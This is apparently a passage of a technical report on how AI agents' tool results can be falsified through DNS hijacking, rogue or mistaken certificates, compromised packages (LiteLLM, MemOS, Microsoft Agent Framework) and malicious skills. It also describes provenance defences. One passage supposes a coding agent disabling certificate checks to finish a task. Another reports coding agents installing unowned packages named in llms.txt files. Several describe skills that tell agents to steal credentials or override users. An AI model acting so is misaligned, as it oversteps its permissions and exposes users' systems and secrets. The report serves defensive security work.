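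This protection fails if the attacker controls the domain itself. An attacker who has hijacked the registrar account can publish whatever random value the CA asks for, and one who has bought a lapsed domain is its rightful owner and can get a certificate like anyone else. In both cases, the CA has followed its rules and the certificate is accurate, because its holder does control the name. But that holder is not the party the developer intended when adding the name to a configuration file.

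| Failure | Who reaches the wrong server | Can the attacker get a valid certificate? |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised resolver or office router | Its own users | Normally not |
| Hijacked registrar account | Everyone | Yes |
| Lapsed domain with a new owner | Everyone who still uses the name | Yes |
| Diverted network route | Part or all of the internet | Only if the diversion also catches the CA's checks |

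### Software updates diverted through DNS

Two groups of attackers have used DNS to replace software updates, both by targeting programs that skipped the checks above. The security company Volexity published the earlier case in August 2024. According to Dark Reading's *China's Evasive Panda Attacks ISP to Send Malicious Software Updates*, Volexity began investigating in mid-2023, when malware infected several systems. It traced the infections to a group it calls StormBamboo, which was altering DNS responses for domain names that programs used to fetch automatic updates.

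The group changed DNS responses at an internet provider, so the victims' own equipment could have been working properly. Volexity could not confirm how the group made the changes on the provider's routers. The activity stopped after some of the provider's equipment was left offline.

The targeted programs fetched updates over unencrypted HTTP and did not properly check the installers' digital signatures, so they downloaded and installed malware instead of the updates. Either TLS or a proper signature check would probably have stopped the attack. A TLS connection would have failed for lack of a valid certificate, and the malware would not have had the software maker's signature.

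IMDA's *StormBamboo uses internet service providers to deploy DNS poisoning campaign*, an advisory from Singapore's communications regulator, recommends DNSSEC against such attacks. DNSSEC would help if the software makers had signed their domains and the customer checked the signatures independently. A customer who relied on the same internet provider to check them would gain little.

The other, more recent case comes from the security company ESET, whose *PlushDaemon compromises network devices for adversary-in-the-middle attacks* (November 2025) describes a group that breaks into routers and other network devices near its targets. A program on the device forwards DNS queries to a server the attackers control. When a query is for a name connected with software updates, that server answers with the address of a machine that supplies malicious updates. ESET studied this most closely for Sogou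 Pinyin, a Chinese typing program, and saw the group hijack many other popular Chinese programs in similar ways.

ESET found the tool in 2024 through a file on VirusTotal, a site where people share suspicious files. The file contained web addresses that the group was known to use. ESET has recorded victims of malicious updates as early as 2019, in the United States, and as recently as 2025, in Cambodia. The Cambodian victims included an automotive company and a branch of a Japanese manufacturer.

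Sogou Pinyin's updater also used plain HTTP. In the same office, pip would have refused to connect to install examplelib, because it checks the registry's certificate by default. An agent with a tool that uses plain HTTP, perhaps for an old internal service or a data feed, would be as exposed as the updaters were. The attacker could mislead the agent by changing a version number or price, without supplying a program.

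### DigiNotar

In 2011 an attack also got past the certificate check, through a break-in at DigiNotar, a Dutch CA that browsers around the world trusted. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in, and *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reports its findings.

The intruder entered DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the CA servers on 1 July and created the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the break-in on 19 July, revoked the false certificates it knew about and brought in a security company. By the end of the month it believed it had contained the problem. But it had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains, and somebody was using it to intercept traffic in Iran.

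Hoogstraaten and colleagues judged that the attackers most likely combined the false certificate with DNS cache poisoning, which means getting a resolver to store a false record. This would explain why the traffic came in peaks with sudden drops, since stored records expire. The false record would have sent users to the wrong server, and the false certificate made that server look like Google's. Either alone would have been much less useful to the attackers.

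The investigators counted 298,140 internet addresses that had received the false certificate, about 95% of them in Iran. They used DigiNotar's logs of the requests that many browsers send to the CA to check whether a certificate is still valid. The browsers ran this check correctly, but it didn't protect their users because DigiNotar had overlooked the false certificate and so had not revoked it.

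The discovery came from a Chrome user outside the company, who noticed an odd warning and reported it on Google's message boards, according to PBS's *Internet Security Attacks on Iran Google Users Went Undetected for 2 Months* (2011). Chrome had a built-in list of acceptable keys for Google's sites, so it could reject a certificate that other browsers accepted. The headline's "2 Months" is a slight exaggeration, since seven weeks passed between the first false certificate and 28 August, when the contents of the false Google certificate became public. Fox-IT places the large-scale attack in August.

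Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates but could not confirm that the list was complete, because the intruder had tampered with DigiNotar's logs, which were kept on the same servers the intruder controlled. Since no one could tell which certificates were genuine, the only safe course was to stop trusting the affected authorities altogether, including those behind Dutch government services.

### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

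A CA can also issue a false certificate by mistake. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina CA issued twelve certificates for the address 1.1.1.1 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing and that somebody had entered the wrong address. The certificates named a fictional company, and most of the domain names on them did not exist, so Fina can't have checked who controlled those either.

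A resolver's certificate is unusual because it contains an IP address. A device can't look up its resolver's name before it has a resolver, so it connects to a known address and checks that the certificate lists that address. Someone who impersonated the resolver at 1.1.1.1 could therefore give false addresses to devices that use it for encrypted DNS. The tools on those devices would still check the certificate of each server they contacted, so the attacker would need another false certificate to pose as the advisory service.

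Cloudflare lists three things that an attacker would have needed to misuse the certificates:

- a certificate and its private key, which Fina says never left its control and which it says it has destroyed
- a victim whose software trusts Fina
- a position from which to intercept traffic between the victim and 1.1.1.1

The middle condition depended on the victim's software. Microsoft included Fina in the list of CAs that Windows trusts, but Apple, Mozilla, Android and Chrome did not. Two tools on one Windows computer could therefore have treated the same certificate differently if one used Microsoft's list and the other came with a copy of Mozilla's. Few developers know which list each of their agent's tools uses.

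Cloudflare found no sign of misuse. It searched past BGP announcements for diverted routes and found none, but it had no reliable way to detect interception close to a user.

People found the certificates in public logs. A post on the forum Hacker News raised the issue on 1 September 2025, and Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent through its official channel. Cloudflare took up the case on 3 September, after *Incident Report* (Youfu Zhang, 2025) described the certificates on a public mailing list and noted that three were still valid. Microsoft blocked the certificates that evening, and Fina had revoked them all by the next morning.

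### From browsers and updaters to agents

None of these incidents involved an AI agent. The known victims were people using browsers and ordinary programs looking for updates, so the risk that an agent will receive false results through DNS or a false certificate is inferred from other software. The inference is fairly safe with respect to the mechanism, because an agent's tools use the same resolvers, network routes and CAs as everything else on the machine. It is much harder to say how often this would happen. An attacker who wants to mislead an agent may find it easier to run a cheap router or publish a malicious package.

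When a certificate check fails, a browser fills the screen with a warning, while an agent's tool returns an error message to the model. One user's report of such a browser warning exposed the DigiNotar attack. Kraishan's trials suggest that models usually detect errors of this kind, but it is less clear that they would report that the error might mean an attack. When a false certificate passes the check, the model can judge the server only by the content it returns.

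The CA/Browser Forum and the browser makers have tightened the certificate system considerably since 2011. Some improvements apply before a CA issues a certificate, and these protect agents as much as anyone. Others depend on checks that browsers perform but an agent's tools often don't.

### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency was a response to DigiNotar. CAs submit their certificates to public logs run by several independent organisations. A domain's owner can watch the logs and report any unfamiliar certificate. To make CAs take part, many browsers reject a certificate unless it comes with signed proof of submission to at least two logs.

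The logs reveal false certificates only after they have been issued. In the 1.1.1.1 case, the first certificate appeared in February 2024, about eighteen months before anyone raised it publicly. Cloudflare runs some of these logs and alerts its customers to false certificates for their domains, yet it missed certificates for its own best-known address. Its system did not raise alerts for certificates that contain IP addresses, it had not turned on alerts for all its domains, and it had too many legitimate certificates to review by hand. A small company that runs one tool server has far fewer certificates to watch but may not know that the logs exist.

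Software outside the browser is a bigger gap for agents. Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky because most DNS clients do not require proof of logging and would have accepted the certificates even if Fina had kept them out of the logs. Python's standard TLS module, which many agent tools rely on, does not require proof either. An attacker with an unlogged certificate from a trusted CA would probably fail against an up-to-date browser and succeed against such a tool, and the domain's owner would see nothing in the logs. Cloudflare says it is working to bring these checks to DNS clients and other software.

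### Checking a domain from several places

A CA checks a domain over the internet, so an attacker may be able to divert the connection. The CA/Browser Forum cites incidents at KLAYswap and Celer Bridge, two cryptocurrency services, in which attackers hijacked network routes, passed a CA's check and used the certificates to impersonate websites. The check had reached the attacker's machine, which returned the random value the CA expected.

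CAs now have to repeat the check from distant locations. A local diversion may affect the check from one location, but checks from the others will still reach the real server and find the value missing. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements* has required at least four remote locations besides the CA's main one since 15 June 2026, and requires five from 15 December 2026. They must be at least 500 kilometres apart, and the ones that agree with the main location must cover at least two of the regions served by internet address registries. The locations may not share stored DNS answers, because one false record could then affect all their checks.

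With four or five remote locations, the CA may issue the certificate even if one of them gets a different result. An attacker therefore has to falsify the results at the main location and at least three of the four remote ones today, or four of the five from mid-December. The rules don't limit the number of attempts, but enough locations must get matching results in a single attempt.

An attacker close enough to the real server to intercept all its traffic would still pass the check from every location. So would someone who has hijacked the registrar account, because the official records would be the same from every location. The rule also doesn't help if a CA neglects the check, as Fina did, or if an intruder issues certificates from inside the CA, as happened at DigiNotar.

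Since 15 March 2026, certificate authorities must check DNSSEC signatures when they look up the DNS records they rely on to issue a certificate. A domain owner who signs those records makes it harder for an attacker to get a certificate by forging them. This benefits even agents whose own machines never check DNSSEC.

Domain owners can also publish a CAA record, which lists the certificate authorities (CAs) allowed to issue certificates for their domain. The record can also limit issuance to a particular customer account or method of checking control of the domain, and CAs must obey these limits from 15 March 2027. Someone who can divert a website's traffic but can't alter its DNS records would then find it much harder to get a certificate for a domain that uses these limits.

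### Shorter certificate lifetimes

The longer a certificate lasts, the more likely it is that the domain has changed hands or somebody has stolen the key. A CA can revoke the certificate when that happens, but the CA/Browser Forum considers revocation too unreliable to depend on. Someone has to notice the problem, the CA has to act, and the client has to check with a separate service, which may be slow or unavailable. Expiry avoids these steps because the date is in the certificate and clients reliably enforce it.

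The Forum therefore voted in April 2025 to shorten certificate lifetimes in stages. No member voted against, though five CAs abstained. The same vote shortened how long a CA may reuse an earlier check on a domain when issuing a new certificate. A CA could reuse a check on the last permitted day to issue a certificate that runs for the full term, so the sum of the two limits is the longest time a certificate can remain in use after anyone last checked who controlled the domain.

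| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Maximum age of the domain check | Longest time since a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days | 796 days |
| From 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days | 400 days |
| From 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days | 200 days |
| From 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days | 57 days |

Shorter certificate lifetimes mainly help against leftover certificates. Suppose the advisory service buys a domain from someone who kept a valid certificate and its key. If that person could intercept the service's traffic, they could have impersonated it for more than two years under the old limits. By 2029, they will have less than two months.

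Limiting certificate lifetimes helps less against an attacker who can get a new certificate, such as the buyer of a lapsed domain, or one who needs only a few days. With a 47-day lifetime, the false Google certificate issued on 10 July 2011 would have expired around 26 August, two days before it became public and after weeks of interception. A rogue CA might also ignore the limit. Ordinary TLS libraries check whether a certificate has expired but not whether its lifetime was too long, so a tool could accept a false certificate that is valid for ten years.

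### Inspection proxies, added roots and skipped checks

A tool may accept certificates that the CA/Browser Forum's rules do not cover, because the rules expressly exclude authorities that a company runs for its own internal use. Software makers do not distribute the root certificates of these private authorities, so an administrator adds them to each machine's list of trusted roots.

Many companies add their own root certificate to the trusted list on employees' machines so that they can inspect encrypted traffic. When a tool on one of these machines connects to the advisory service at advisories.example.org, an inspection proxy intercepts the connection, creates a certificate for that name and opens its own connection to the real service. The tool accepts the certificate because the company's root is on its list. The proxy can then read and change the whole exchange, much as an API router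 can with model traffic. The tool never sees the real server's certificate, so it depends on the proxy to check that certificate properly.

Companies may have legitimate reasons for inspecting traffic, such as blocking malware, but whoever controls the proxy or the private root can falsify any result that passes through, and no public log would show it. Any other root certificate added to the machine creates the same risk, whether it came from malware, a debugging program or a software image that somebody else prepared. A reply can therefore be false even when the advisory service's address is correct and the certificate passes every test.

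Added roots also lead people to switch off verification. If a tool comes with its own list of CAs, the company's root isn't on it, so the tool's connections through an inspection proxy fail with certificate errors. The proper solution is to add the root to that list, but ignoring the errors is quicker, and most networking libraries have a setting for it.

Once the setting is on, the tool accepts any certificate from any machine, so a false DNS answer is again enough to connect it to the wrong server. The hijacked updaters had roughly the same weakness. A coding agent with shell access could turn the setting on itself if it treats a certificate error as just another obstacle to finishing its task. The developer might never notice, because later results would look normal. The software that runs the agent can prevent this by not letting the agent change the setting or the list of trusted roots.

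Xie and colleagues leave wrongly issued certificates out of their model. This is reasonable for public CAs, because known attacks of this kind are rare, but it assumes that the tools check certificates and that nobody has tampered with the list they check against.

### DNS flaws in local tool servers

DNS has also caused a security problem in MCP software, in which an attacker calls the tools rather than giving the agent a false result. Some developers run an MCP server on their own computer and connect to it over HTTP. They may leave out authentication because they assume only programs on the same machine can reach it, but those programs include the browser.

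Browsers normally prevent a page on one site from freely using another server, and they tell servers apart largely by name. In an attack called DNS rebinding, the owner of a malicious website changes the address behind the site's name to that of the visitor's own computer. Because the name is the same, the browser lets the page communicate with a server running on that computer. Certificates do not help, because these local servers generally use plain HTTP. The server itself has to check whether the request names a website it does not belong to.

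Several of the MCP project's own development kits did not make this check by default. The project fixed the TypeScript kit in version 1.24.0 (OSV's *CVE-2025-66414*, 2025), the Python kit in 1.23.0 (listed by GitLab) and the Go kit in 1.4.0 (*CVE-2026-34742* in NVD, the US government's vulnerability database). Similar advisories followed for the Java kit (GCVE's *GHSA-8jxr-pr72-r468*, 2026), the Rust kit (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-42559*) and the Ruby kit (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-63118*).

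The Java advisory attributes the flaw to a missing check that the MCP specification already required. It warns that an attacker could call any tool on the server "as if they were a locally running MCP connected AI agent". The harm depends on the tools. If one writes to a database or notes file that the agent later reads, the attacker could plant false information there, which the agent would then receive from its own genuine server. The advisories do not report that anyone has done this.

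In the TypeScript, Python and Go kits, the flaw affects only HTTP servers that run locally without authentication, a set-up that the project's security guidance advises against. Servers that communicate through standard input and output are not affected, because a web page cannot connect to them. Updating the Python kit protects servers built in the usual way, but according to GitLab, developers who built their own from lower-level parts have to configure the protection themselves.

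## Package registries: when the tool itself has been replaced

The fix for the DNS flaw in MCP's Python kit comes as a newer package from PyPI, which also distributes much of the other software around an agent. Pip's certificate and hash checks cannot verify that a project's real maintainers uploaded its package.

An agent depends on package registries both before and during its work. A developer first installs the agent's framework, its tool servers and the libraries these need from PyPI or from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. A coding agent then installs more packages as it works, some of which no person has looked at. Attackers exploited the first dependence several times in 2026, and researchers showed that the second is just as real.

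### From a package to a false result

Most packages need other packages, which need others in turn. Python and JavaScript normally run all of them inside one program with few barriers between them, so even a small indirect dependency can read almost everything the agent's own code can, including its credentials and the conversation with the model.

A compromised library can also change what the agent reads. Suppose the advisory tool in the examplelib case uses one. The service sends "2.3.1" over an encrypted connection. Once the tool decrypts the reply, the library can replace it with "2.2.0" in the program's memory before the model sees it. This can happen even though DNS gave the right address, the certificate was valid and the reply arrived intact. The program's log may not show the change, because the library can alter that too.

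An API router can alter the same text later, on its way to the model, but a compromised package can also change files on the machine. An agent that rereads a file to confirm an earlier result may therefore get the same false answer.

### LiteLLM

LiteLLM is a Python library that gives programs a single interface to many model providers. On 24 March 2026, an attacker published two malicious versions of it on PyPI. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that people could have received them without asking for LiteLLM, because agent frameworks and MCP servers install it as a dependency.

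LiteLLM's maintainers traced the break-in to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in their automated build. Datadog Security Labs' *Litellm And Telnyx Compromised On Pypi* (2026) describes a wider campaign that compromised Trivy on 19 March, then packages on npm and products of the security company Checkmarx, then LiteLLM, and on 27 March another Python package, telnyx. The attacker uploaded the malicious LiteLLM versions directly to PyPI, and the project's public source code contained no malicious code.

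The malicious code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to the attacker. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack to PyPI, writes in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the code also spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run software together.

The sources disagree about how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, and its chief executive and chief technology officer repeat the figure in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). But according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), 1 hour and 19 minutes passed before anyone reported the malware, and 2 hours and 32 minutes before the registry blocked it. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of these versions.

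The longer figure, 2 hours and 32 minutes, is much more plausible than 40 minutes. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installations a week, or about 1,700 a minute. At that rate, 40 minutes would produce only 68,000 installations of all versions, well short of the 119,000 downloads. The longer period would produce about 258,000, of which 119,000 is 46%. That fits PyPI's conclusion that 40% to 50% of installations did not specify a version and took the newest. The number of downloads is not the number of victims, because an automated build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day.

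FutureSearch noted at 13:03 UTC that the owner's account had closed the public GitHub report of the problem as "not planned", and that hundreds of bots were flooding the discussion. FutureSearch took this as a sign that the attacker controlled the owner's accounts. An agent that looked up the project's known problems then would have found a genuine GitHub page on which the owner appeared to have dismissed the report.

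### MemOS

MemOS, an open-source framework from the company MemTensor, stores information for agents between conversations and returns it when they need it. *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news article based on foreign coverage, reports that malicious versions of MemOS appeared on npm and PyPI between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC on 23 September 2026. The attacker used a maintainer's GitHub account to put the malicious code into the project's repository.

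The article doesn't report the number of downloads or the time of removal. About 11,500 people had starred the project on GitHub, but stars measure interest and are weak evidence of how many people installed the bad versions.

The code again stole credentials, this time from 13 categories, but it ran in a different place. One of the affected npm packages connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent with broad access to its user's computer. In that package, the malicious program ran whenever the agent started or recalled a memory, and each recall passed it the text of the user's current prompt. The program also contained functions for publishing itself in other packages, which explains the word "worm" in the headline, but nobody had seen it spread that way.

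### Microsoft's Agent Framework

Microsoft Agent Framework is an open-source toolkit for building agents. In a statement of 25 November 2026, Microsoft confirmed that someone had uploaded two versions of the framework's Python package to PyPI without authorisation on 17 November, and that both contained credential-stealing code.

The first malicious version appeared at 20:35 UTC and the second 33 minutes later. *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), published by the security company Wiz, reports that both were unavailable by about 21:30. Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes* gives the time as roughly 21:20. At its usual rate of about 41,000 downloads a week, or four a minute, the package would have had around 200 downloads in that time, some of them of older, clean versions.

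The attacker used a free public service to receive the stolen data, and Wiz confirmed that the service had captured at most 50 deliveries. One machine could have sent several, because the code ran every time Python started in an affected environment, even if nobody used the framework. A single delivery could still contain working credentials for a company's cloud account.

KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) explains that the malicious versions installed the genuine core of the framework, so applications kept working and nothing looked wrong to users. The second upload came after somebody had reverted the first, so the attacker could still publish after the bad version was removed. By 22 November Microsoft had not explained how the attacker got that ability.

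Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reports that only this Python package was affected, not the framework's other Python packages or its .NET components. Microsoft advised companies to rebuild affected environments and replace any credentials that the code could have read. It also took the project's GitHub repository offline and gave no date for its return.

| | LiteLLM | MemOS | Agent Framework |
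|---|---|---|---|
| Date in 2026 | 24 March | 23 September | 17 November |
| Time available | 2 h 32 min | Uploads spread over 3.5 hours, removal time not reported | 45 to 55 min |
| Downloads | Over 119,000 | Not reported | Perhaps 200 |
| How the attacker published | Credentials stolen through Trivy | A maintainer's GitHub account | Unexplained |
| Public source code | Clean | Malicious | Clean |
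| What the code took | Credentials | Credentials and prompts | Credentials |

The row on source code shows which attacks defenders could have detected by comparing the package with the public code. For LiteLLM and Agent Framework, that comparison would have found a difference, and build records can automate part of it. For MemOS, it might have found none, because the attacker had changed both the package and the repository.

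### Stolen credentials and false results

No account of these three attacks describes a falsified tool result, but the MemOS code ran when the agent retrieved stored information, so it could probably have changed the memories as well as reading the prompt. The attacker seems not to have been interested in changing them.

Credential theft works the same way on every machine, and the attacker can sell or reuse whatever is stolen. To profit from a false result, however, an attacker has to know what the agent is working on and wait for somebody to act on the answer. Falsifying results therefore makes more sense against a chosen target, such as a trading firm, than against everyone who installs a compromised package.

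Known cases may also overrepresent credential theft, because a credential stealer has to send what it takes somewhere, and investigators can look for that traffic. Code that only changes a number inside a program sends nothing, so it could go unnoticed for longer, and its victims might blame the model. A lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence of absence for this kind of tampering than it would be for theft.

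In February 2026 an attacker used a stolen npm token to publish an update to the command-line version of Cline, a coding agent. The update installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines without asking (CSO Online's *Compromised npm package silently installs OpenClaw on developer machines* (2026)).

Attackers also use stolen credentials to replace more tools. PyPI describes a cycle in which they take publishing tokens from developers' machines, use them to put malware into other popular packages, and steal more tokens from the people who install those packages. LiteLLM was compromised this way five days after Trivy. OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Hits TanStack, OpenSearch, and Mistral with Mini Shai-Hulud* tracked a worm of this type through 170 npm packages. The worm also reached guardrails-ai, which developers use to check model output, and the client libraries of the French AI company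 Mistral, which programs use to exchange text with its models. Malicious code in these libraries could alter model output or approve output that should have been rejected.

Microsoft had been through this cycle before November. In May, according to StepSecurity, an attacker with stolen publishing credentials uploaded, within 35 minutes, three malicious versions of durabletask, a Microsoft package with over 400,000 downloads a month. Wiz has not linked that attack to the one on Agent Framework.

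### Agents as installers

A person who installs a package has usually heard of it or at least glanced at its page, but an agent may take the name from whatever document it is reading.

Many websites now publish a file named llms.txt, which summarises their documentation for language models. Researchers scanned 6,214 domains and found 120 of these files pointing to packages or domains nobody had registered. They registered a few of the names and published harmless test packages under them. Within an hour, coding agents including Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes were running the test code inside the networks of startups and Fortune 500 companies. Four Signals' *Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed unowned code inside corporate networks* (2026) summarises the study, which Ars Technica reported in August.

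The 120 files come from at most about 2% of the domains, so most documentation did not have this problem. The summary also doesn't include the number of agents that read the files and declined to install anything, so the experiment shows that agents in well-defended companies will install packages this way, and quickly, but not how often.

The documentation files were authentic and arrived intact from the right company's server, but their ordinary installation instructions contained a wrong name. As with a lapsed domain, whoever claims the name passes every later check. Four Signals also describes one live case in which an agent would fetch and run a malicious program without adding it to the project's list of dependencies, so a developer who reviewed that list afterwards would not see it.

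**Invented names** come from the model itself. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code and checked every recommended package against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named a package that did not exist. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

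Many of the mistakes were repeatable, which helps an attacker, who has to register a name before a model invents it. When the researchers reran each prompt that had produced an invented name ten more times, 43% of the names appeared every time and 39% never reappeared. An attacker could collect the frequent ones by asking a model the same questions that developers ask.

These rates are too old to apply to current agents. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and wrote code without being able to look anything up, whereas an agent can search the registry first. An agent that tries to install a missing package also gets an error message, which Kraishan's trials suggest it will usually notice. But if somebody has registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent gets no error message. Searching the registry does not help either, because the package is there. The agent's software would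 have to check something else, such as how old the package is, who owns it or whether the company has approved it.

An attacker may not need the agent to install anything. On 5 June 2026 someone used a contributor's account to add configuration files to durabletask's GitHub repository, and these files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. StepSecurity found that the same account had been used in the May attack. Hours after the June attack, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. Most defences against malicious packages act when somebody installs a package, so they would not have checked these files.

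### Skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent uses to perform a particular task. Users download skills from public registries much as they download packages, and some of the same attacks have occurred there.

Skills are harder to screen than ordinary packages because their instructions can themselves be harmful. A scanner can search a script for known malware, but a sentence telling the agent to collect configuration files may look like part of a legitimate backup task. Defences against prompt injection don't help much, because the user installed the skill so that the agent would follow it.

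In February 2026 researchers found more than 230 malicious skills for OpenClaw that posed as tools for jobs such as trading cryptocurrency and managing social media. The skills' documentation persuaded users to install malware by presenting it as a necessary companion program. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that OpenClaw's developers admitted they could not review the large number of skills people submitted.

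The security company ESET produced a much larger count by examining 900,000 skills in public repositories. During the first half of 2026, the number it considered suspicious rose from around 10,000 to over 25,000, and the number it blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 (Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*). The later figures are roughly 3% and 0.3% of the skills examined. The increases probably came partly from growth in the total number of skills and partly from ESET getting better at finding the bad ones.

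ESET says these skills can steal data, install malware, override the user's instructions and subtly change how the agent behaves. The last two are the closest any of the 2026 reports come to describing falsified results. A skill for looking up security advisories could contain instructions to treat one source as final or to leave certain warnings out of the agent's answer. The developer would then get a false report even though the tool results were correct. However, ESET is describing what these skills can do, and Palmer's article gives no case in which one misled somebody about a fact.

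The attack with the most installations took place on skills.sh, a registry owned by the cloud company Vercel. Zenity Labs, a security research group, found that attackers had first published harmless copies of existing skills under similar names. Once the copies had enough installations, the attackers added instructions for the agent to collect SSH keys, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them off. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that one family of these skills had reached more than 1.7 million installations.

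That figure counts installations, and one person can account for many. It doesn't separate installations of the harmless version from those of the malicious one, and Zenity could not say how many people lost anything. An installation count is a poor reason to trust a skill, since the attackers here built up the count before using it. Reviewing these skills on the day of installation would not have been enough either, unless the reviewer also restricted the agent to loading the exact text reviewed.

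Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills that Zenity identified, but copies already on users' machines stay there until users delete them. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that somebody had reserved, apparently for later attacks.

Skills can also depend on packages, so a safe skill can lead to an unsafe installation. On 4 November 2026 Microsoft released skills that help coding agents build applications with Agent Framework. Thirteen days later, an agent that followed such guidance and installed the newest version of the framework while the malicious release was available would have received the credential stealer, even though the skill itself was genuine. Nobody has reported that this happened. But a company that checks its agents' skills and its Python packages separately could easily miss the connection, particularly if the skill tells the agent to install a package halfway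 through a task.

### Lock files and waiting periods

PyPI recommends two habits to people who install packages. One is using a lock file, a local list of exact versions and hashes that prevents new releases from being installed. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the software, was unaffected in March because it used fixed versions of its dependencies. A lock file gives less protection when a project adopts a release it has never used, as in the examplelib upgrade.

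The other habit is to wait before installing new versions. Installers such as pip and uv can refuse any version that is less than, say, three days old. PyPI blocked the malicious LiteLLM after 2 hours and 32 minutes and the malicious telnyx after 3 hours and 42 minutes, and the Agent Framework versions lasted less than an hour. A three-day wait would have kept out all of them. PyPI suggests setting the wait for the whole machine, which also covers packages that an agent installs, without relying on the model to apply it. The software that runs the agent should stop the agent from changing the setting, because both installers allow exceptions.

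Waiting only works if somebody else finds the malware in the meantime. That is likely for a popular package, which security researchers scan soon after each release. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM, for example. It is less likely for a package that is registered under an invented name and installed by only a few agents. Such a package would pass a three-day wait if nobody reported it in that time. The settings in pip and uv also don't apply to skills.

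The wait also delays the most urgent releases. In the examplelib case, version 2.3.1 fixes a known flaw, so an agent that waits three days leaves the flaw open for that long. Dependabot and Renovate, two widely used programs that propose updates, skip the wait for security fixes by default. An agent that followed the same rule would use the advisory reply to decide whether to wait, so anyone able to falsify that reply could also get the agent to install a release published that morning.

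## Software provenance: what build records and signatures establish

Comparing the malicious LiteLLM and Agent Framework packages with their projects' public source code would have exposed them, but few people do this by hand. Tools can automate part of the check using software provenance, a verifiable record of where a package came from and how it was built.

A good build record can show that a particular build service produced a package from a particular repository, but not that the code is harmless. Several times in 2026, attackers published malware whose records passed every test.

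### Hashes and signatures

Usually, a maintainer commits source code to a repository, a build service turns the code into a package, a registry stores the package, and an installer downloads it.

The hashes in a lock file protect the last step, when a package is downloaded and installed. A version number alone protects less, because one PyPI version can consist of several files, and anyone with the project's credentials used to be able to add another file to a release that was years old. PyPI no longer accepts new files for older releases, as Trent notes in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026* (2026).

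Unlike a hash, a signature can give information about who made a file. For years, maintainers could sign their PyPI uploads with a personal PGP key, and users who had the matching public key could verify the signature, but hardly anybody knew which key was the right one. PyPI dropped PGP in 2023, after an audit in which only about a third of recent signing keys could be meaningfully checked.

npm signs packages itself. Its signature covers the name, version and hash, so a developer can confirm that a file from a mirror is the one npm published. This doesn't help against a hijacked account, because npm signs whatever a logged-in publisher uploads.

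### Sigstore

Long-lived signing keys are easy to lose and attractive to steal. Sigstore, an open-source signing service, avoids them by relying on identities that people and build systems already have:

1. The signer creates a new key and proves its identity to Sigstore, for example as an email account or as a particular automated workflow on GitHub.
2. Sigstore's certificate authority issues a certificate that binds the identity to the key and expires after ten minutes.
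3. The signer signs the file and throws the key away.
4. A public transparency log records the signature, which shows that the signing happened while the certificate was valid.

Whoever verifies the file checks the certificate and the log entry, and confirms that the identity is the expected one. There is no old key to steal, and a project can watch the log for signatures made in its name, much as a domain owner watches Certificate Transparency logs. But someone who takes over the GitHub account or the workflow can get a valid certificate, just as someone who takes over a domain can.

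### in-toto and SLSA

Sigstore can sign any file or statement. The in-toto framework provides a standard form for statements about software, with a subject (a file's name and hash) and claims about it. The framework can also cover a whole production process. The project's owner signs a plan that lists the steps and who may carry out each one, and everyone who carries out a step signs a record of its input and output files. A verifier can then detect a missing step or a file that changed between two steps.

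SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) sets out what a build record should contain and how hard it should be to forge. Level 1 requires a record to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key away from the project's own build scripts. npm's build records use the SLSA format and Sigstore signatures.

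### The Update Framework and bills of materials

An attacker who can hide the real package may not need a fake one. In the examplelib case, a mirror could keep serving last month's package list, which doesn't include version 2.3.1, and the agent would conclude that no fix was available.

The Update Framework (TUF) prevents attackers from passing off an old list of a registry's files as current. The registry uses separate keys, some of them kept offline, to sign the list of files, a snapshot that ties the lists together, and a timestamp that soon expires. An updater rejects a list that has expired or is older than one it has already seen. Because the keys are separate, an attacker who steals one online key can't replace all three. Sigstore distributes its own root keys through TUF.

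A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components and their versions. The supplier writes and may sign it, and the customer's software checks it against lists of known flaws. It helps most after an attack, because a company with an SBOM for each of its agents can quickly find the ones that contain a compromised LiteLLM version. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) provides a schema for an equivalent list for agents. However, a list written in advance will not include packages that the agent chooses during a task.

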